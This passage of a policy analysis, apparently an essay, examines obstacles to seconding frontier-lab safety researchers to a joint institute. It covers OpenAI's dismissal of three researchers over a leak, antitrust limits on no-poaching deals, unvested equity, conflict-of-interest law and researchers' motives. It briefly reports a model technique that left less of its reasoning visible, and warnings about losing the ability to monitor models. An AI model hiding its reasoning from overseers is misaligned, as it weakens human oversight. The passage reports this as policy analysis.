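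Hindustan Times traces the dismissals to a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, was the source and wanted to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear, and OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

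OpenAI first said publicly that its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 9 October its research leaders added that they had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, but they did not publish details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

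The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and argued that it had damaged their own work on limits across companies. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt.

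Korbak said the only reason the company gave him, in conversation, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In her account, she had that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

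Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has kept its findings private and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Either account would worry someone considering a secondment. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people whose work depended on outside contacts broke its rules badly enough to lose their jobs. If the researchers are right, they were dismissed for conduct their managers had accepted weeks earlier. A secondee would deal every working day with people from rival companies rather than a non-profit, so she would want the limits in writing before she went. Korbak also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His evidence is second-hand, but if he is right, some researchers may turn down a joint post they would have accepted in the summer.

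### When colleagues recruit one another

Even a researcher who keeps every secret might not return to the lab that lent her. After two years of working with people from other labs, she knows which of them she would like to keep working with, and they have seen how good she is. The labs could agree not to hire one another's secondees, but such an agreement between competitors risks breaking antitrust law.

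In September 2010, the US Justice Department filed a complaint against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar and settled with them the same day. It alleged that pairs of these companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, meaning that they would not approach people who hadn't applied for a job. Apple and Google had such an agreement by 2006. The companies worked together on some legitimate projects, but the agreements covered all their employees, including those who had nothing to do with a joint project. The Justice Department regarded the agreements as a restraint on competition for workers because cold calls are one of the main ways skilled people learn what they could earn elsewhere.

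The settlement barred the companies from making such agreements for five years. It did not compensate the employees, who brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 people. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million to settle it. In June 2025, the European Commission also fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's staff.

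A promise not to recruit can still be lawful if it is ancillary to a real collaboration, meaning that it serves a separate, legitimate project and is reasonably necessary to it. The 2010 settlement allowed the companies to restrict direct approaches to employees in joint development projects, joint ventures and the shared use of facilities. The restriction had to be in writing, name the project, cover only employees whom the companies expected to be directly involved, identify them with reasonable specificity and have a fixed end. The settlement has expired and never bound OpenAI or Anthropic, but it remains a useful guide to what the Justice Department once considered acceptable.

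In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California applied the same principle to two agencies that supplied travelling nurses. AMN passed some of its assignments to Aya, which agreed not to solicit AMN's employees. The court held that the promise was ancillary to their collaboration, because without it AMN might not have shared assignments with a competitor that could use the arrangement to take its staff. A joint institute could similarly argue that labs might not lend it researchers without such a promise.

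State law also limits no-hire agreements. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California court refused to enforce a clause that barred a client from hiring any of its consultant's employees. The client had hired a man who never worked on its contract, and the court left open whether a narrower clause would have been valid. So a promise by three labs not to approach the 40 people working at an institute during the project would have a fair chance of being upheld, while a promise not to hire anyone from one another's safety teams probably would not. The labs would also need to be careful about agreeing on secondees' pay, because competitors who fix wages can break antitrust law.

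SEMATECH's promise not to hire its assignees without their employers' agreement fits the lawful model fairly well, since it covered people in a real joint project. A ban on members approaching each other's researchers would go further, but a researcher could still apply to a rival herself. If approaches from rivals account for half the chance that Ines never returns, a perfectly effective ban would save her lab $3 million of the $63 million release cost in the earlier example.

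Ines could lose more than her lab would gain. A researcher like the one Meta reportedly offered $250 million would give up a lot by agreeing that the most likely bidders could not contact her for two years. A no-solicitation clause might therefore persuade a lab to release its best researchers but deter them from going.

### Whether the labs need an antitrust waiver

Congress gave joint research some legal protection in 1984, two years after the founding of MCC, when it passed the National Cooperative Research Act. It later extended the law to joint production. Companies used this law to register the hundreds of consortia mentioned earlier. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal.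 If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety collaborations could qualify, because the law covers theoretical analysis, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output. If labs agreed to stop developing a type of model when it crossed a danger threshold, a court could see this as a restriction of output even if every lab's motive was safety.

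That distinction helps clarify a public argument in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in the essay that called for slower AI development, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between labs, through a standards body or by issuing waivers. He warned that cooperation could otherwise run into antitrust problems.

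Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, objected that the companies wanted an antitrust exemption while also asking for new regulations, which he saw as barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Cohere competes with the labs that would write the standards, so Gomez has a commercial interest, but his concern is reasonable. Three companies that agree on how fast to move and what counts as safe could also agree on rules that a smaller company can't afford to meet.

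OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Yildirim adds that the Obama administration clarified that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks, and that some experts think the same guidance could cover AI safety coordination.

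Amodei and Lehane may both be right about different activities. A shared pause is a hard antitrust case, while a joint laboratory that studies interpretability is the kind of project the 1984 law was meant to protect. The labs could probably lend researchers to such a laboratory without a waiver, as long as the researchers did not discuss prices or product plans and any limit on recruitment was narrow. If the labs also used it to agree to slow down, the whole project would face more antitrust risk. Lawyers might then advise a lab not to send senior people who could influence its release schedule, and those people are often among the strongest researchers.

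A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would remove some of the uncertainty. Claims Journal describes it as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would let researchers from different labs speak more freely about dangerous behaviour, but it would not permit the labs to agree on hiring or release a researcher from her duty of secrecy to her employer.

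The agencies could also explain how existing law applies. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead notes that Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. His vote is consistent with his suspicion of waivers, because guidelines help companies obey the law rather than excusing them from it. Labs that don't want to wait for new guidelines can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific proposal through a business review, which Felstead considers more onerous. Requesting a review of a joint laboratory with a defined research programme and a no-solicitation clause limited to its own staff would still be asking for much less than permission to coordinate the pace of AI development.

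## Unvested equity and deferred pay

Even if Ines's lab agrees to lend her and the lawyers find no obstacle, she may lose millions of dollars by going, because frontier labs pay researchers largely in equity that vests over several years.

### How labs spread out equity pay

Vesting is how an employee earns equity the company has promised. A typical grant vests over four years, and an employee who resigns keeps the vested part and loses the rest. Many grants also have a cliff, a minimum period of work before anything vests. With a one-year cliff, someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. Companies often add refresh grants each year, each with its own schedule, so that a valued employee always has unvested equity to lose by leaving.

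The equity is usually options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth most to people who joined early. Anthropic's staff can exercise their options at an average price of $2.91 a share, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share for which the employee pays nothing. Most of Anthropic's units vest over four years of service, but staff also had to wait for the company to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that new staff must stay six months before any equity vests.

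OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it for new employees that December, The Wall Street Journal reported. Someone who joins OpenAI after two years at a joint institute would therefore start earning equity immediately. The change does not help a researcher who resigns from OpenAI with most of a grant unvested.

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which they can sell on the stock market. Job offers collected by Levels.fyi, a website on tech pay, show Google grants that vest 33, 33, 22 and 12 per cent over four years. An employee who left after two years on that schedule would forfeit 34 per cent of the grant, compared with 50 per cent if it vested evenly.

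Vested equity is normally safe, but OpenAI's exit agreements put that in doubt. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and put about $1.7 million at risk, according to The New York Times. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the provision and released most former staff from their promises. A researcher at a joint institute might have to publish something that embarrasses her old lab, so she would want to be sure the lab could not cancel her vested equity.

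### A two-year post and an $8 million grant

Suppose Ines has a grant worth $8 million that vests evenly over four years. Together with her $500,000 salary, it pays her $2.5 million a year, as in the earlier example. She leaves after one year for a two-year post at the institute, when $2 million has vested and $6 million has not.

| Arrangement | Effect on Ines | Effect if the shares triple | Equity the lab pays during the post | Still unvested afterwards |
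|---|---|---|---|---|
| She resigns | Loses $6m | Loses $18m | None | None |
| Leave, vesting paused | Gets $4m late | Gets $12m late | None | $6m |
| Leave, vesting continues | None | None | $4m | $2m |

The last two columns use the original share price. If the shares tripled before she left, the lab would pay $12 million under continued vesting. Such a rise is quite possible. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a tender offer, a company-organized sale in which selected shareholders can sell at a set price. Sellers could include current and former employees, and the price was $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The public offering seven months later was priced 3.2 times higher.

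If vesting pauses, every remaining instalment arrives two years late. Ines returns $4 million behind and doesn't catch up until two years after her grant would have finished vesting. Meanwhile, the share price could fall, or she could lose her job before the rest vests. Missing refresh grants could cost her more than the delay. If her lab would normally give her $2 million a year in new grants and skips her twice, she loses $4 million for good.

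Continued vesting costs Ines nothing, but her lab pays $4 million for two years of work it does not direct. The release cost already includes this $4 million as part of her $5 million in pay, so an institute that reimbursed only her salary would cover $1 million of that pay. Continued vesting also gives her less reason to return, because she would have only $2 million left to vest at her lab, compared with $6 million if vesting had paused.

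The $4 million is 80 per cent of Ines's pay for the two years, but only about 6 per cent of her lab's $63 million release cost. If a lab has accepted the other losses, paying her equity as well is a fairly cheap way to get her to say yes. A lab that offers leave but pauses her vesting can say it released her, while making it likely that she will decline.

A rival lab that wants to hire Ines can replace her $6 million with its own shares, which might also triple in value. A non-profit institute has no shares to offer, so it would need $6 million in cash to match what she loses, or $18 million if her lab's shares had tripled.

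### Why she can't simply sell or waive her shares

Ines can't sell unvested shares because she doesn't own them yet. Company rules generally forbid employees to transfer them, and few outsiders would want to buy them. A buyer would lose the money if Ines resigned before the shares vested, and she would have less reason to stay once she had been paid.

Vested shares in a private company are easier to sell, but the company usually decides who may buy them and when. Employees may have to wait for the next tender offer, and the company sets its terms. That gives a lab some influence over former employees, who may need its permission to sell their shares.

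Ines could instead give up her unvested shares, but that would cost her as much as resigning, and her new colleagues would find the waiver hard to trust. If she is on leave, her lab could make up the loss with a large refresh grant when she returns, even if it promised nothing beforehand. A convincing waiver would have to bind the lab as well as Ines, and would probably have to cover future grants.

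### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. They briefly fell below the offer price on 24 November and closed at $91.88 on the 27th, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

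Anthropic's public offering gave staff a market for their shares, but most of those shares were subject to a lock-up, an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell for a fixed period afterwards. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. They can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results, according to The Business Times and IBTimes UK. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives an earlier date, after the first quarterly results, but IBTimes UK's account follows the company's filing.

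The biggest single release of shares comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that is sooner, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, gives 17 May 2027 as the latest date. The founders must keep most of their shares for 365 days. After the early selling windows, most employees will have to schedule sales in advance, and Mint reports that many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell.

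Researchers who resign keep their locked-up shares and can sell them on the same dates as those who stay, because the lock-up covers former employees too. If Ines had $20 million in vested Anthropic shares, she could have raised about $2 million before tax on the first day, enough to live on through a two-year post. The lock-up is a weak reason to delay a move, much weaker than vesting.

Anthropic's staff could still lose a lot by leaving. On 30 September, holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, The Business Times reports. The remaining $46 billion averages $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although people who joined early probably hold most of it. The vested share had risen from 51 per cent to 61 per cent in three months, so a smaller share of the gains now depends on staying.

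Staff also hold restricted stock units. Even long-serving employees could not receive these shares until the offering met a required condition. Anthropic expects to record another $23.7 billion in expenses for the units over an average of 2.1 years, about the length of a secondment. That figure is based on the units' value when the company granted them, and many are now worth more.

The number of people who have become rich is less clear. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. That is equal to nearly two-thirds of the roughly 940 people the company employed at the end of 2024. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Reuters could not verify the models behind either figure.

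### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the offering. He had spent around three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

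Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would. The size of his grant is not public. If he had an $8 million grant that vested evenly over four years, with the first six months' worth vesting at the six-month mark, staying two more months would have brought him $1 million.

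His case shows that a researcher who has worked at two leading labs may leave despite unvested equity. But he had been at Anthropic only briefly and still held equity in OpenAI, which presumably made leaving easier. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares damaged his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He admitted that giving up the shares would make his arguments easier to defend. Zvi reported on the day of Anthropic's offering that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

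### How shares can bias judgement

Equity can distort a researcher's judgement even if she means to be honest. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe an experiment on this kind of bias in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read the same file about a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted how much a judge would award. Those playing the injured person predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant, although everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the file.

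Ines would have far more at stake. If she found a flaw that delayed her lab's next model, and the news lowered its share price by 10 per cent, her $6 million in unvested shares would lose $600,000. She might ask for one more experiment before she believed the result, and her colleagues at the institute could not easily tell whether she was being cautious or protecting her money. The experiment also suggests that selling her shares on arrival would not remove all the bias, because she formed many of her views about her lab's safety while she owned the shares.

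Shares in her company could make a researcher more careful, since a serious accident might destroy both the company and her savings. But shareholders receive the gains from a successful launch, while other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster, so this caution doesn't fully offset the incentive to launch.

Anthropic seems aware that employees' equity could conflict with its mission. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' finances against the interests of people affected by its conduct, a duty that doesn't apply to employees thinking about their own savings. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, citing Axios by way of Fortune, reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock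 fell to zero. It also reports that Amodei has worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees committed to the company's mission.

### Shares and government service

Conflict-of-interest law makes equity a bigger obstacle if the shared effort belongs to a government. In the US, 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for an executive branch official to work personally and substantially on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her own financial interests. Testing one company's model and writing a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies, such as frontier labs, both count as particular matters.

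The law also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and any employer. If Ines joined CAISI on leave from her lab, the lab's interests would count as hers even if she had sold every share. The same applies to a company where she has arranged a future job, so resigning with a promise that she can come back would not solve the problem.

A regulation lets officials work on matters that involve publicly traded companies if their holdings in those companies are worth no more than $15,000. At Anthropic's offer price, that is 180 shares. The agency can also grant a waiver if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the integrity of her work, but that would be hard to argue for a $6 million stake. Otherwise she must stay out of the matter or sell. An official who had to avoid everything that affected the leading labs could do little of the work at a body that tests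 their models.

Selling can mean a large tax bill, so US law lets officials postpone paying it. Before selling, Ines could ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. If she then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days, she would owe no capital gains tax until she sold those. On $20 million of shares that had cost her almost nothing, she would postpone about $4 million in tax at the top federal rate of 20 per cent, before surtaxes. The certificate does not postpone the income tax due when restricted stock units vest, and advisers who serve as part-time "special government employees" can't get one.

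None of this helps with shares she can't sell. A researcher who left Anthropic for CAISI in December 2026 would still have most of her vested shares in the lock-up, unless the company and its banks made an exception. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027 either. Federal ethics rules usually allow 90 days for a required sale, so she might need an extension and would have to avoid matters affecting Anthropic until she sold.

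Continued vesting is risky too. Another law, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outsiders to top up an official's government salary, with exceptions for some existing benefit plans. A lab could instead let Ines's shares vest early, before she takes office. Boeing once paid five executives to reduce what they would lose by moving to government jobs. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court found no violation because Boeing had paid them before they became officials. Early vesting would also leave Ines with no unvested shares to return for, and her lab might not want to pay for that.

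British rules give departments more discretion. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare shares whose value they could influence through their work, and to follow their department's instructions about keeping, managing or selling them. Breaking these rules is normally a disciplinary matter rather than a crime. The UK does not seem to offer officials a general tax deferral like the American one, so a researcher who had to sell shares with a gain of £10 million could owe about £2.4 million at the top rate of capital gains tax.

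These laws would not apply to a private institute. It could let Ines keep her shares and bar her only from judging her own lab's models, but governments might then give less weight to its findings.

### Whether unvested equity keeps people from leaving

Research on ordinary companies suggests that unvested equity reduces departures, at least for a while. *The Option to Quit* (2018), by Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep, examines companies that gave stock options to a wide range of employees. Fewer employees left in the years after a large grant. But departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen before, which suggests that the options mostly delayed exits.

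*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018), by Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner, studied an accounting change in the mid-2000s that led many American firms to let executives' options vest early. More chief executives left voluntarily once they had less to lose by leaving. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of firms, because the accounting change gave firms a reason to speed up vesting that had little to do with whether their executives wanted to leave.

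If the same pattern holds at AI labs, a recruiter should pay attention to when grants vest. A researcher with $6 million unvested may turn down a post but accept it two years later, when she has only $2 million left to lose. Refresh grants make these low balances rarer, since labs can time the grants to keep the people they most want.

Vested wealth has the opposite effect. Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, in *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), found that employees became more likely to leave for start-ups after their company went public, but no more likely to leave for established firms. They suggest that people with valuable shares could better afford the risk. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed but withdrew. Skilled inventors left the companies that went public, and those who stayed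 produced less valuable inventions. Both findings suggest that Anthropic's offering could free some strong researchers to leave. A joint institute is risky, like a start-up, but it can't offer them the chance of another fortune.

These studies offer little evidence about people with $100 million. Someone who gives up $6 million loses 86 per cent of her wealth if she has $1 million in other savings, but less than 6 per cent if she has $100 million. However, people with large vested holdings often have large unvested ones too. In September, 39 per cent of the total gains on Anthropic's options were unvested, so even a very rich employee might lose a large fraction of her wealth by resigning.

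Researchers who plan to give their money away may also want to stay. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares at up to three to one, and Infobae reports that about half of the staff take part. If Ines meant to donate her $6 million and all of it qualified for the full match, resigning would cost her chosen charities $24 million.

Some of that money could eventually pay for researchers to work outside the labs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. If AI share prices fell, researchers would therefore lose less by resigning, but there would also be less money to hire them.

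## What safety researchers themselves want

If Ines's lab agrees to lend her and lets her shares keep vesting, joining the institute costs her little or no money. She could still turn it down, because the move would change which models she can use, how much say she has over what her lab releases, what she may publish, whom she works with and where she lives.

### What a move would change

The newest models may be the hardest thing to give up, because safety researchers now use them as tools as well as studying them. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a year earlier he had written his own code with some help from Claude, but that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments at a pace he could never have matched alone. His comment appears in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the signatures and comments on an open letter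 by lab employees.

Labs often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a researcher who left a lab for a shared institute with only public models would have an older assistant. If she worked twice as fast with the lab's internal model as with a public one, a year's work at the lab would take her two years at the institute. Someone who cares mainly about solving the problem might refuse to join for that reason alone.

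Computing power also matters to safety researchers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, partly because of a shortage of resources. He wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had lost out to products. Later that month he joined Anthropic, which could supply the resources he needed.

Researchers also stay at their labs to influence what their company releases. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra inside OpenAI helped stop its launch, whereas a researcher at a joint institute could only have published a warning. But this motive lasts only while managers listen. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 after the company signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that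 he had spent months urging stronger restrictions. An institute may therefore find it easier to recruit from labs that ignore their safety staff than from labs that take them seriously.

The desire for good colleagues could lead researchers to join the institute or to stay away. The institute could bring together the best people from three labs, which no single lab can do, but Ines would get that benefit only if the others came too. If she and five others of her standing would each go only if the other five did, either all six would go or none would, which is the same weakest-link problem the labs face.

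Zwetsloot and colleagues, in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), asked 524 people with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences where they would live. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and France. An institute in San Francisco or London would suit most lab staff because they could keep their homes. Switzerland's fourth place is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a neutral site, but the survey dates from 2019 and covered AI researchers in general.

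Career risk probably depends on seniority. Ines's lab can promise to keep her job open, but it can't easily promise to give her team back after someone else has run it for two years. A researcher who doesn't yet lead a team has less to lose, and might build a reputation faster at the institute than at a large company.

### What scientists give up for freedom to publish

Economists have measured one of these motives, the freedom to publish, by estimating how much pay scientists will give up for it. Simply comparing salaries is misleading, because firms that let their researchers publish may also hire better researchers and pay them more. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one. Among offers to the same person, those that gave more room for science paid less,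 by an amount that later writers usually put at about a quarter of salary.

Later studies suggest that scientists differ widely around an average like this. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann's *A taste for science?* (2010) draws on a survey of more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from peers, and more about salary and access to resources. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates to weigh jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid jobs that didn't. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, while more than a third would give it up for no extra pay. Sauermann and Roach's earlier working paper on 1,400 life scientists also found that the extra pay they would want for giving up publishing varied widely.

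*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* finds a 28 per cent gap between academic and industrial pay, which falls to 13 per cent after allowing for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career. So more than half of the pay academics seem to give up reflects differences between the people rather than between the jobs.

If Ines valued freedom to publish at a quarter of her $2.5 million annual pay, it would be worth $1.25 million to her over a two-year post. That could be enough for her to take the post if her lab kept paying her in full, but it would offset only about a fifth of the $6 million in unvested equity she would lose by resigning.

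The figure may be too high for lab staff, who chose industry and so may resemble the students who cared more about resources. It may also be too low for safety researchers, because one who can't publish loses recognition, as a biologist would, and also knows that rival labs may keep making a mistake she has learned to avoid. None of these studies covered people with that reason to publish, or with pay anywhere near Ines's.

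Ines could find it harder to publish at the institute than at her own lab if three companies' lawyers had to check every paper for trade secrets. At her lab, only one company's lawyers need to agree.

### What surveys of researchers have asked

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask for their views on AI and its institutions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports whom researchers trusted to shape AI in the public interest. It draws on the same survey as *Skilled and Mobile*, in which 17 per cent of those invited took part. Researchers had high trust in international and scientific organizations and moderate trust in most Western technology companies. These results suggest that researchers might trust a joint institute, but they could trust it without wanting to work there.

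*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey, which received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 per cent. About 70 per cent of respondents thought AI safety research should get higher priority. Again, the survey included no question about whether they would do that research themselves.

MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. So more than a third of the respondents still doing alignment work had no employer directing it. Some of them may have wanted independence, and others may have failed to get a job at a lab. Alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to reply.

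None of these surveys asked whether researchers would join a joint laboratory, let alone for equal pay. Sauermann and Roach's method would suit the question well. A surveyor could ask lab researchers to choose between their present job and a two-year institute post at the same pay, changing one feature at a time, such as access to unreleased models. The answers would show which feature changed the most people's minds, though they would still be hypothetical.

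### The case for staying and the case for leaving

Some safety researchers work at frontier labs because they think the labs' work is dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith put the chance that the kind of technology these labs are building destroys humanity's future in double digits. He took a job at Anthropic anyway because he thought he could do more good by helping to shape the character and values of Claude, its AI model.

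Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a related argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company that rushes ahead, ignoring most safety concerns, but employs about ten people who take them seriously. They can't stop the company, but they can carry out precautions that take few resources and that nobody else there would bother with. Shlegeris works outside the labs, so he was not defending his own job.

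The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and also the most likely to have pushed for improvement. If a lab's most worried researchers all left for a joint institute, the lab would have fewer people willing to object to its next launch.

Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and time for problems that affect the whole industry. A joint institute could at least let researchers work on such problems, since one lab's staff rarely see enough of another lab's work to study them.

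In September 2026, Josh Engels announced that he had left Google DeepMind for METR. He had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He wrote that there was "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from in training, whether current precautions are good enough, and whether researchers are on track to solve alignment.

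A joint institute might study the same questions, so Engels is the closest public example of the kind of researcher it would want. METR also let him study more than one lab, which no single lab could offer. It had investigated agents from OpenAI and would soon spend weeks studying Anthropic. He may also have accepted less pay, since METR has no shares to offer. But METR judges the labs from outside, and Engels might feel differently about an institute whose members were the companies he had declined to join.

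Much of the disagreement is about whether a lab changes its plans when its own staff object. If it does, a good researcher can reduce the danger from within, but otherwise she may mainly help the lab build better products and look more responsible than it is. Outsiders rarely see whether objections changed a lab's plans, and the answer could differ between companies or change when a new manager arrives.

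The two sides would also want different contracts. Someone persuaded by Carlsmith's reasoning might accept a dual appointment but refuse a full-time secondment, because she would want to keep working on the next model. Someone persuaded by Brundage's reasoning might reject both, because the lab would still employ her, and prefer to resign and join the institute. An institute that offered only full-time secondments might suit neither researcher.

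### What people say when they leave

The table gives some prominent departures, with the reasons that each person gave publicly.

| Researcher | Left | Went to | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Safety was losing out to products |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic | More focus on alignment and hands-on research |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Independent policy work | Independence and freedom to publish |
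| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | METR | The scale of the danger |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, by September 2026 | Work to bring more people into reducing catastrophic risk | AI was advancing faster than safety research |

Chughtai announced his resignation two days after Engels did. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he called on companies to slow down, become more transparent and coordinate their development. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic earlier that month despite having unvested equity.

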